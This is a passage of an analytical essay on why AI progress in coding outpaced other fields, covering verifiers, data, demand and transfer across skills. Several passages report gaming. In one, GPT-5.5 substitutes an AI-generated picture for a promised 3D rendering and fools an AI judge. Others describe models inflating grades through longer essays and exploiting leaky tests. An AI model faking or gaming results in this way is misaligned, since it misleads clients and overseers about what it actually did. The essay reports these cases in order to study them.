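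Some of the improvement may have come from better working conditions. For its newer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent, which examined the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This is a form of checking, though it happens after training and the checker is imperfect. But Claude Opus 4.8 worked under nearly the same conditions as Fable 5 and scored only 8.3%, so the models themselves must have improved too.

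Training models on this kind of work with rubrics or AI judges would be difficult, as the Center for AI Safety's experience shows. The center built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. After the center adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects that the judge accepted.

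If those errors were random, training might still work. Assuming the judge accepted all the good projects, it would have wrongly accepted about 12% of the bad ones, and $J$, Gupta and Joshi's measure of the remaining signal, would be about 0.88. The judge also ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But a model could probably learn to exploit some of the judge's errors. For one architecture project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, but instead of rendering it, supplied an attractive picture from an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which requires the same skill with professional software that the AI models lack. Training against a judge that can't do this could easily produce better fakes.

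In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the index, only two points more than Fable 5, while Fable 5.2 scored 23 points more than Fable 5.1. The table below compares this jump with the two models' results on other tests. It uses the odds of success (successes divided by failures) because a gain of a few percentage points means more when a score is already close to 100%.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Odds multiplied by |
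|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9 |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 3.4 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 2.3 |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 1.6 |
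| Knowledge work, rubric score (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 1.2 |

The odds depend on how hard each test's tasks are, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, performance improved more on freelance projects than on coding, the opposite of what we would expect if ease of checking alone drove progress. The rubric score for knowledge work improved least. It should probably have risen more if practice on rubric-graded office work had caused the jump in freelance projects. Claude Opus 5.5 fits the same pattern, since it narrowly beats Fable 5.2 in the head-to-head rating on the same knowledge-work test (1800 to 1785) but completes about half as many freelance projects.

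Apart from the freelance projects, the largest gains were in reading charts and controlling simulated robots. Both require a model to understand images or space, as do many of the freelance projects. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design and animation, and says it can create animations and educational videos in code. Better vision and coding could therefore explain much of the jump on the freelance projects, even if no one had a reliable way to grade finished designs.

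None of this shows how much Anthropic spent on such work. A gain of 23 points after a gain of two looks more like deliberate effort than steady general improvement, but that is a guess. If Anthropic did pay for a large collection of design tasks, that would support the demand explanation, though a defender of the checking explanation would want to know how Anthropic graded them. A program can check parts of a design, such as the dimensions of a floor plan, but not whether a client would like the whole.

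### Thousands of ordinary tasks

Freelance design is a small part of the economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader range of jobs, as part of a project that covers more than 40 models and 20,000 task examples. They started with the US government's list of what people do in each occupation and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote two examples of each task and had five models attempt each example. People with experience in the job judged how a manager would rate each result on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means the result is just good enough to use without changes.

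On tasks that take people three or four hours, the models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found few signs of sudden leaps in particular kinds of work.

Success also depended little on a task's length. Starting from a 60% success rate, making a task ten times longer lowered the rate by about eight percentage points. With the slope that METR uses for software, the rate would fall to 17%. The Center for AI Safety found no decline with length on its freelance projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that a person can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

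This makes time horizons, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate, a misleading way to compare office work with code. When success hardly falls with task length, a small improvement in the success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. Raising the rate from 50% to 58% multiplies the horizon by 11 on the curve from Mertens and colleagues, but by only about 1.45 on METR's. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the horizon doubles every 3.8 months, which sounds as fast as progress in software, while success rates rose by eight to 11 percentage points a year, a respectable but much less dramatic gain.

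The checking and demand theories both predict that AI should advance much faster in some fields than in others, so neither fits broad improvement well. General gains from bigger models and better training fit it better. Both theories also struggle to explain the differences that do appear. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at 47%, although law is lucrative. Text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 73%, and few people would name them as a priority for AI companies. Law's last place is consistent with the checking theory, but maintenance isn't obviously easier to check than finance, so the theory doesn't explain the rest of the ranking.

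People who credit easy checking for coding's lead have a better reply, which is that the study set a low standard for success. By Mertens and colleagues' fitted curves, models produced usable work on about 63% of one-hour tasks but superior work on only about 28%. Reading one finished document also shows little about whether an AI could do the job, because mistakes may surface weeks later. The newest models in the main comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, when companies were still expanding their training on office work, so the study can't show whether their later spending has paid off.

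### Computer use

Computer use is easy to check and valuable to employers, yet in 2025 it was about two years behind software. One possible explanation is the lack of public data. Programmers publish their code, but hardly anyone publishes a record of what they saw and clicked while filing an expense claim, so a model rarely succeeds at these tasks to begin with. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted training tasks that a model could already complete at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 0.5% chance of completing an office task on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts about 73% of the time and learn nothing from them.

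Website owners can also obstruct AI agents. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. Once a company has a copy of public code, nobody can stop it from practising on that code in the same way.

Computer use has since improved quickly. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.2 completed 89.3% of a partial set of tasks from OSWorld 2.1, and GPT-6 Astra completed 79.5%. OpenAI reports that Astra, with changes to the software that runs it, completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did. People who attribute coding's early lead to cheap checking or to commercial demand can reasonably say that computer use was only delayed, and that it improved quickly once companies had paid for enough simulated websites and programs to practise on. But that would mean a skill can be checkable and valuable and still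 be delayed by a lack of training data.

Although AI agents score high on desktop tasks, the Center for AI Safety still considered operating professional software among the weakest skills of the agents it tested in 2026. Part of its evidence was the AI judge that failed to inspect 3D models properly.

### Prose

Prose has plenty of public data but is hard to check. If producing a competent page of English counts as advancing, AI advanced in prose before it advanced in software. That is good evidence that public data was important in the early years.

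Progress in AI writing since then is much harder to measure, because no program can reliably tell an excellent essay from a competent one. *AI与人* (张, 2026) describes a study led by the University of Cambridge in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash graded 761 undergraduate essays. The researchers gave the models marking criteria and the expected spread of marks, and told them to justify each judgement before giving a mark. Even so, the models chose the same degree class as the human examiners only about half the time, marking down the best essays and marking up the weakest.

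This tendency to give middling marks need not matter much in training. RLVR compares each attempt with its group's average and divides by the spread, so squeezing the marks towards the middle changes nothing if their relative distances stay the same. A more serious problem is that every model gave higher marks to longer essays with wider vocabulary and more complicated sentences. A model trained on such marks could raise its score by writing longer, fancier essays without improving the argument.

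The graders were also very consistent, giving almost the same mark when the researchers submitted the same essay at different times. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) distinguishes this reliability from validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Its example is a ten-word spelling test. Different markers will agree on the score, but the score is weak evidence of how well a student writes. A test suite for code can have the same weakness, but a programmer can often expose a fault the tests missed by running the program on another input, and there is no equivalent check for a dull paragraph.

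Readers' reactions can mislead too. In the Cambridge study, staff and students could not tell AI feedback from human feedback after the researchers had cut it to the same length. They thought less of the AI comments once they learned which ones those were. Companies can train models on readers' preferences, but those preferences depend partly on who readers think wrote the text.

A first impression may also miss a fault that appears only across many pieces of writing. *AI 176 part 1 doing it live* mentions a reader who was impressed by Fable's first story, then noticed that it kept writing similar ones. A grader that sees one story at a time can't penalize that repetition. But creative work has improved even without a good verifier. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes a video with a twist ending that Fable 5.2 made from a single request. He considers it creative and close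 to the work of a human expert. We don't know whether creative work would have improved faster with a good verifier, because nobody has measured AI's progress in prose well enough to compare it with code.

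## Whether the causes can be given separate shares

Comparing fields rules out any single explanation for coding's lead but leaves several possible causes. These causes can be given meaningful percentage shares only if their effects simply add together. A foundation that wants better forecasting tools might ask, for example, whether easy checking accounts for 60% of coding's progress and public data for 25%. If each cause makes the others more effective, that question may have no single answer.

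### Why the percentages don't add up

Suppose, using invented numbers, that easy checking makes AI improve four times as fast in a field, abundant data three times as fast, and strong demand twice as fast. If these effects multiply, AI improves 24 times as fast (4 × 3 × 2) in coding, which has all three advantages, as in a field with none.

| Cause | Multiplies progress by | Progress without it | Progress lost | Share of the logarithm |
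|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy checking | 4 | 6 | 75% | 44% |
| Abundant data | 3 | 8 | 67% | 35% |
| Strong demand | 2 | 12 | 50% | 22% |

The losses sum to 192% because most of coding's progress in this example needs more than one cause, and we count that progress again each time we remove one of those causes. A cause's effect also depends on what a field already has. Easy checking adds only 3 to the rate of a field with no other advantages, but 18 to that of a field that already has the data and the demand.

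Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they give shares that do sum to the whole, apart from rounding. Checking's share is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 24} \approx 0.44$$

This works only if the effects multiply. If they added instead, coding would progress at 1 + 3 + 2 + 1, or 7, and checking would account for half of the increase. Some causes may also be useless alone. A model learns nothing from perfect tests if every attempt fails. Removing either the tests or the data that made the first successes possible would eliminate all the progress from RLVR, so no formula can divide the credit between them.

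The shares also depend on which field we compare with coding. Programs can check mathematics about as well as code, so checking explains little of any difference in progress between the two, however much it helped both. It could still explain much of coding's lead over law.

### Causes that produce one another

In practice the three causes affect one another, though the example treats them as independent. Public code comes with tests, which make new code easier to check. Code that visibly works is easier to sell. Revenue pays for better verifiers and more practice tasks, and customers produce new data when they accept or reject a model's suggestions.

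Suppose buyers stopped paying extra for AI-written code once they had no easy way to tell whether it worked. Removing checking would then also remove the effect of demand, and progress would fall from 24 to 3 instead of 6. The loss would be 87.5% rather than 75%, and checking's share of the logarithm would rise from 44% to 65%. Both calculations are correct, but only this one credits checking with the demand it creates.

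Experiments with random rewards show how closely data and checking can interact. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model specialized in mathematics that gained 29.1 percentage points on a benchmark when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 points when trained with random ones. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore seemed to need no information about which answers were right. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

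One explanation, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports, is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. But memorization may not explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two versions of an OLMo model, one trained mostly on web pages and the other also on selected, task-focused material. Both versions then learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards, but their results differed. A model's earlier training data can therefore change the effect of even a random reward.

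Accurate checking still matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards help only when the practice problems are narrow and the model already strongly favours good methods for solving them, conditions that most reinforcement learning doesn't meet. But a researcher who worked only with that Qwen model might credit correct rewards with about a quarter of its progress, while one who worked with Llama would probably credit them with much more.

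### Two economic models

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe a loop in which work produces data and data improves the machines that do the work. It doesn't matter whether a person or a machine did the work that produced the data. In the simplest version, where data on one task doesn't help with any other, a machine's productivity at task $i$ is

$$\psi_i = f_i D_i^{\eta}$$

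Here $D_i$ is all the data accumulated on the task, $f_i$ is how effectively the machine uses it, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each addition less useful than the last. With $\eta$ at 0.2, a value Farboodi and colleagues use in their illustrations, doubling the data raises productivity by about 15%, and doubling productivity takes 32 times as much data.

The main explanations for coding's lead all fit this model. Public code is part of the data that AI developers started with. Demand affects how much of a task the economy produces, and so how quickly new data arrives. Ease of checking belongs in $f_i$, because Farboodi and colleagues suggest that a task yields useful data faster when its results are easy to verify.

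Whether a head start in data lasts depends on how easily the economy can replace one kind of work with another. If replacement is hard, two tasks with the same $f_i$ end up with equal amounts of data even if they started with unequal amounts, but the effect of a difference in $f_i$ lasts. With the numbers from one of the paper's illustrations, a task with four times the $f_i$ of another ends up about 4.7 times as productive. If kinds of work are close substitutes and differ enough in $f_i$, production can shift towards the tasks with the most data, which then pull further ahead. The share of coding's lead that we should credit to old public code could therefore shrink or grow over time.

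In the model, inherited data also determines how fast automation spreads at first, while newly accumulated data matters more later. This resembles the idea that public code gave AI coding its start. But in the basic model, diminishing returns later slow automation, whereas AI's progress in coding sped up. Farboodi and colleagues get runaway growth only when they also let the economy accumulate capital, such as data centres. The loop between work and data is probably not enough to explain the acceleration.

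They also consider a "core" of data-rich work, such as software, whose data is of little use to other fields. When the core gets better at using its own data, it can attract capital that would otherwise have gone to automating other work. Coding's lead might then grow partly because other fields receive less investment. The paper derives these effects from its assumptions and doesn't estimate their size in real jobs.

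Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, separate two kinds of checking that most accounts of coding combine. "Agent measurability" is the share of tasks that developers can turn into a measurable goal cheaply enough for a machine to do the work for less than a person's wage. "Human measurability" is the share whose results a person can afford to check. The cost of checking a result is

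$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the checker's wage, $S$ is the checker's experience and $t$ is how long the truth takes to emerge. That time ranges from milliseconds for an error in a program to years for an investment in a start-up. An experienced checker can often foresee the outcome without waiting. But if someone with twice the experience charges three times as much, checking becomes more expensive.

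Programs and users can both often check code easily, but other work may be easy for only one of them to check. A customer can see in seconds whether they like a picture, but no program can reliably judge that for them. A computer could check every line of a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even if no reader could. Users' checks are too slow for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and affect progress mainly through sales, so some of the effect we attribute to demand may come from how easily users can check the work.

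Catalini and colleagues argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to sell widely because users could check them in seconds. This is plausible, but these were also among the first things models could do. Sales of coding agents have since soared, although hours of an agent's work are much harder to check than one suggested line. Catalini and colleagues answer that competition pushes companies to use work nobody has properly checked. If so, strong sales don't show that buyers can tell whether the work is good, and the theory becomes harder to test.

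### What the timing shows

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates can rule out some explanations. Programmers were already paying for AI help in June 2022, when GitHub put its Copilot coding assistant on general sale. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which relies on cheap checking, became a major stage of training over the following year. These dates fit the explanation that data and demand gave coding its early lead and cheap checking then made it improve faster, but they don't prove it.

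Progress sped up at around the right time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI puts the recent pace on the general index at 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't reason.

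METR found something similar on software tasks. The long-run doubling time is 196 days, but it falls to 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024. The last figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since METR's previous set gave 109 days.

The faster pace had a smaller effect than those figures might suggest, at least until late 2025. METR puts the horizon of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in November 2025, or about 6.5 doublings. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, there would have been about five, and the horizon would have been a little under two hours. The speed-up therefore accounts for about 1.5 doublings, which made the horizon nearly three times as long. This probably understates its effect, because the long-run pace includes the recent fast years.

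Showing that checking caused the acceleration is harder. Progress sped up on three of the four measures, but those three mostly test programming and mathematics, so they can't show whether progress also sped up on work that is hard to check. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, even though a program can score the answers. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed a change.

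The dates don't match perfectly either. Another analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, just after o1-preview's release, but the acceleration in the general index to April 2024, five months before the release. Such estimates are rough, but if April is right, something other than the release of reasoning models must have started the change.

More computing power could explain the steady progress before 2024, since public code can't make models keep improving unless developers also find ways to learn more from it. Farboodi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Steady growth is a weaker explanation for a sudden change of pace, but companies also changed how they used computation, spending more on reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer before answering. Epoch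 AI notes that these changes arrived within a few months of one another, which makes it very difficult to separate their effects.

Of the two supposed early causes, data still has the better evidence, because the large revenues came well after Copilot went on sale.

### Longer reasoning

If most of the recent gains come from letting models think for longer, checking might deserve less credit than the timing suggests. Toby Ord tried to measure the contribution of longer thinking in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (inference is the computation a model uses to produce an answer). He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model it was probably based on. For each of three benchmarks, he plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the length of its answers and estimated what it would have scored with answers as short as the earlier model's.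 Any advantage over the earlier model at that length is the direct benefit of reinforcement learning, and the rest of the gain comes from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
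| Mock olympiad qualifying exam (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested an even split, but Ord points out that the model version they used to isolate the effect of training still wrote about twice as much reasoning as the earlier model.

Ord's percentages have the same problem as the invented example. Reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. On the hard competition problems, removing the longer reasoning would eliminate 28 of the 34 points, or 82%. Removing reinforcement learning would eliminate all 34 if the earlier model couldn't benefit from thinking for longer. The two losses would then sum to 182%. Ord's finding matters a great deal for what AI costs to run, because companies pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. It gives much less reason to discount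 checking, since training with a verifier made the longer reasoning useful.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate relies heavily on an OpenAI chart with no numbers on one axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. Newer models can also reach the same score with less reasoning. In April 2025, o4-mini wrote around 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Longer reasoning can't explain that improvement, though better pretraining might.

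Ord's benchmarks consist of short questions, so the results may not apply to METR's time horizons. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks take more work for models, just as they do for people. If a model uses twice the computation to complete a task twice as long, its cost relative to a person's hasn't changed. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, but illustrates the argument with made-up data. If Redwood is right, time horizons grew mostly because models got better at long tasks, not because companies paid for more reasoning per hour of human work.

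### An experiment that could separate the causes

An AI company could settle much of this by training several versions of one base model with equal computing power. It would vary three things:

- the quality of the reward, from a thorough test suite to one that often errs
- the amount of data from the field that the model learns from
- the engineering effort, measured in months of work on building practice tasks and fixing failures

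Researchers would use engineering effort as a proxy for demand, because they can't assign customers to a model but can control the work that customers' money would pay for.

Changing one cause at a time would show how much each contributes when the other two are in place. To find out whether the effects multiply, the company would also have to test all eight combinations of a high and a low setting for each cause. With the invented numbers, the eight rates of progress would be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24 if the effects multiplied, and 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 if they added. People who had no part in the training would need to judge the finished work, since a model can learn to satisfy the tests used in its training. The company would also have to repeat the experiment in a field such as law, because results for code alone can't explain why code is ahead.

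Researchers have come closest to isolating the effect of reward quality. *Rate or Fate?* trained a small model on 10,239 Python problems and changed only how often the verifier passed wrong answers or rejected right ones. The verifier's errors were random, so the model had no lasting weakness to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on the three tests that normally come with each problem to training on about a hundred generated tests. This setup is more realistic because a wrong program that passes the weaker tests does so every time.

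Other studies vary what a model learns before reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controls each stage of training separately. With the same total computation, adding a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies how to divide computation between the stages using chess, where researchers can pretrain a model on human games and then let it practise with a reliable score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* isolates the effect of earlier training especially well because both versions of its model learned from identical attempts. However, its rewards were random, so it can't show how much good checking adds.

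None of these experiments varies engineering effort, so the best evidence about its effect is still the uncontrolled comparison of different companies' models in software and mathematics.

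## Whether gains in code carry over to other skills

The importance of knowing why coding advanced first depends on transfer, meaning improvement at one kind of task from training on another. If training on code and mathematics makes a model better at everything, forecasting and negotiation tools would improve even if nobody built verifiers for those skills, paid for them or collected data on them, and a foundation could simply wait for the next model. If such training improves only code and mathematics, somebody has to provide forecasting and negotiation with whatever coding had, so it matters a great deal whether that was easy checking, paying customers or a large archive of examples.

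### Two readings of benchmark scores

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. In the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so raising that ability improves the model at every task. In the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and companies pay to improve them at the same time.

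In some periods of AI, gains stayed within one skill, and in others they carried over to other skills. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat programs designed for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the benchmark scores behind its capabilities index. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. That sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, including 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

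Epoch AI has also compared how the same models rank on different benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

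The component analysis also found a second, weaker pattern, which barely stood out from chance. Models at one end were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five models nearest that end were all versions of Claude, and the five nearest the other end all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the pattern "Claudiness." If one ability drove every score, this pattern should not exist. Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence for the contingent reading because it matches what Anthropic seemed to be working on. However, Claude's later improvement in mathematics suggests that such profiles can change quickly.

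A correlation between coding scores and scores on other skills doesn't show that gains in code carry over, because separate spending on each skill could also produce it. If companies spend enough on each of two unrelated skills to raise its score by ten points a year, five models released a year apart will rank in the same order on both tests. The correlation will be 1, although training on one skill does nothing for the other. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order.

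The data have other weaknesses. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. Many models lack scores on many benchmarks. For the component analysis, Epoch AI filled those gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are. Nearly all benchmarks are also easy to score, so a strong correlation among them is weak evidence about skills that are hard to score.

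Companies spend large sums on practice tasks for particular industries, which looks like better evidence for the contingent reading. They would have less reason to buy practice in filing expense reports if practice in coding taught models the same skill. But they might still buy it so that models learn the skill sooner. A more direct test is to train a model on one skill and measure how its other skills change.

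### Training on one skill and testing another

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran such a test on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained. They trained several copies with the same reinforcement learning method and 5,000 prompts each, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions on mostly scientific and technical subjects, or the open-ended requests that people make to a chatbot. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the model's final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model, an AI trained on human preferences, which scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer.

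| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
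| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The conversation scores measure how often an AI judge rated the model's answer above a fixed baseline's. The choice of training prompts made little difference to the mathematics and programming scores. Training on mathematics prompts, which included almost no programming, raised the programming score by 24 points, as did training on chat prompts.

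In conversation, however, training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the improvement that chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. More checkable practice didn't close the gap, since another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. When Yin and colleagues used a different AI judge, all the scores fell, but chat training was still well ahead.

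These results support each reading only in part. Training on mathematics gave the model a good deal of conversational skill without extra work, but the rest required training specific to conversation. That training used open-ended prompts and a reward model, an imperfect verifier built from a large collection of human preferences.

The carryover may also be smaller for a model that has already had other training, because almost any reinforcement learning might teach a model fresh from pretraining to answer requests reliably. Yin and colleagues checked for this in mathematics and found that most of the improvement came from better reasoning, not tidier answers, but they reported no similar breakdown for conversation. They also found that training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the programming score as much as 5,000 did. Since so little unrelated training improved programming so much, the model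 probably gained the skill in pretraining, and reinforcement learning mainly brought it out.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, also trained a pretrained model, with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics. With reinforcement learning, its average on four other reasoning tests, covering science, programming, planning and medicine, rose from 30.2 to 51.0. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, rose from 45.7 to 53.2. When the model instead learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, its average on the tests that need little reasoning fell to 29.0 or lower. The training method can therefore matter as much as the subject.

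The improvement was narrower than the average suggests. About two thirds of the rise on the reasoning tests came from the planning test, where the score jumped from 10.7 to 65.4. The two imitation-trained models scored slightly higher on that test, so the original model may simply have been failing to answer in the right format. Programming improved by 11 points, but instruction following improved by less than one.

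### Where transfer fails

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. The models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by an average of 11.08 percentage points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects. The mathematics copy and the code copy both got worse on the group of tests that included law, finance and medicine.

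Some of the scores on those subjects are hard to interpret. A model trained on finance scored 1.28% on a medical test called PubMedQA, down from 3.26% before the training. Each question has only three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. The models probably often failed to answer in the form the grader expected, in which case a change of two points shows little about medical knowledge. The copy that Hu and colleagues trained on other subjects also got worse at that group, so a lack of transfer can't be the whole explanation.

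Differences in the starting models may explain much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions, whereas the two studies that found broad transfer started with models that had only been through pretraining. Leading companies' models can already follow instructions, so further coding practice may improve their other skills less than those two studies suggest. Nobody has tested this at the scale of those companies' models.

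The same training can have opposite effects on different models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Adding code to the Qwen model's training improved its coding but not its performance on every task. A company can't assume that another company's results will hold for its own model.

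Transfer can also fail between two skills that are both easy to check. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a model on logic problems brought it to about 97% on a logic test, while training on mathematics, science or puzzles instead left the score at roughly 30%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum accuracy a trained model should reach in each of four fields. In nine of the 12 pairings, training in one field raised this guaranteed minimum in another. Mathematics helped other fields most and gained least from them. Hu and colleagues also found that mathematics helped code more reliably than code helped mathematics. Spending on code may therefore do less for other skills than the same spending on mathematics.

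Most of these experiments used small models and short questions. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) worked much closer to commercial conditions in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 long programming tasks. The model improved on independent sets of tasks, including three that appeared after they had collected the training data, so it hadn't merely memorized its training tasks.

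After training, the model was less likely to drop a requirement or rely on an assumption it hadn't checked. Keeping track of requirements and checking assumptions would help a forecaster or a negotiator too, but Mehta and colleagues tested the model only on programming. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such data works.

### Judgement and dialogue

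Of these experiments, the closest to forecasting tested calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small model that was trained to judge its confidence in its answers to mathematics problems and then asked obscure factual questions. It got very few right, but its confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, two of the leading models of 2025.

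A model that is nearly always wrong could look well calibrated by expressing low confidence in everything. The researchers also measured whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and it did well on that too. This is good evidence that a model can learn to recognize when it is likely to be wrong in one subject and then do so in another.

Forecasting needs more than that. The answer to an obscure factual question already exists, and the model either knows it or doesn't, but a forecaster who knows every available fact about an election must still judge how likely each result is. Good calibration also isn't enough to make a forecast useful, since someone who always gives the historical average can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

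Gains can also carry over from dialogue to other skills. *MARO* (2026) had models interact with one another in simulated social settings, and the models got better at mathematics and at following instructions. More complicated settings helped more. If the result holds for larger models, a company might have reason to train on social interaction even if it could never sell a negotiation tool. But the experiment can't show the reverse, that practice in code or mathematics makes a model better at negotiating.

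### From mathematics to AI research

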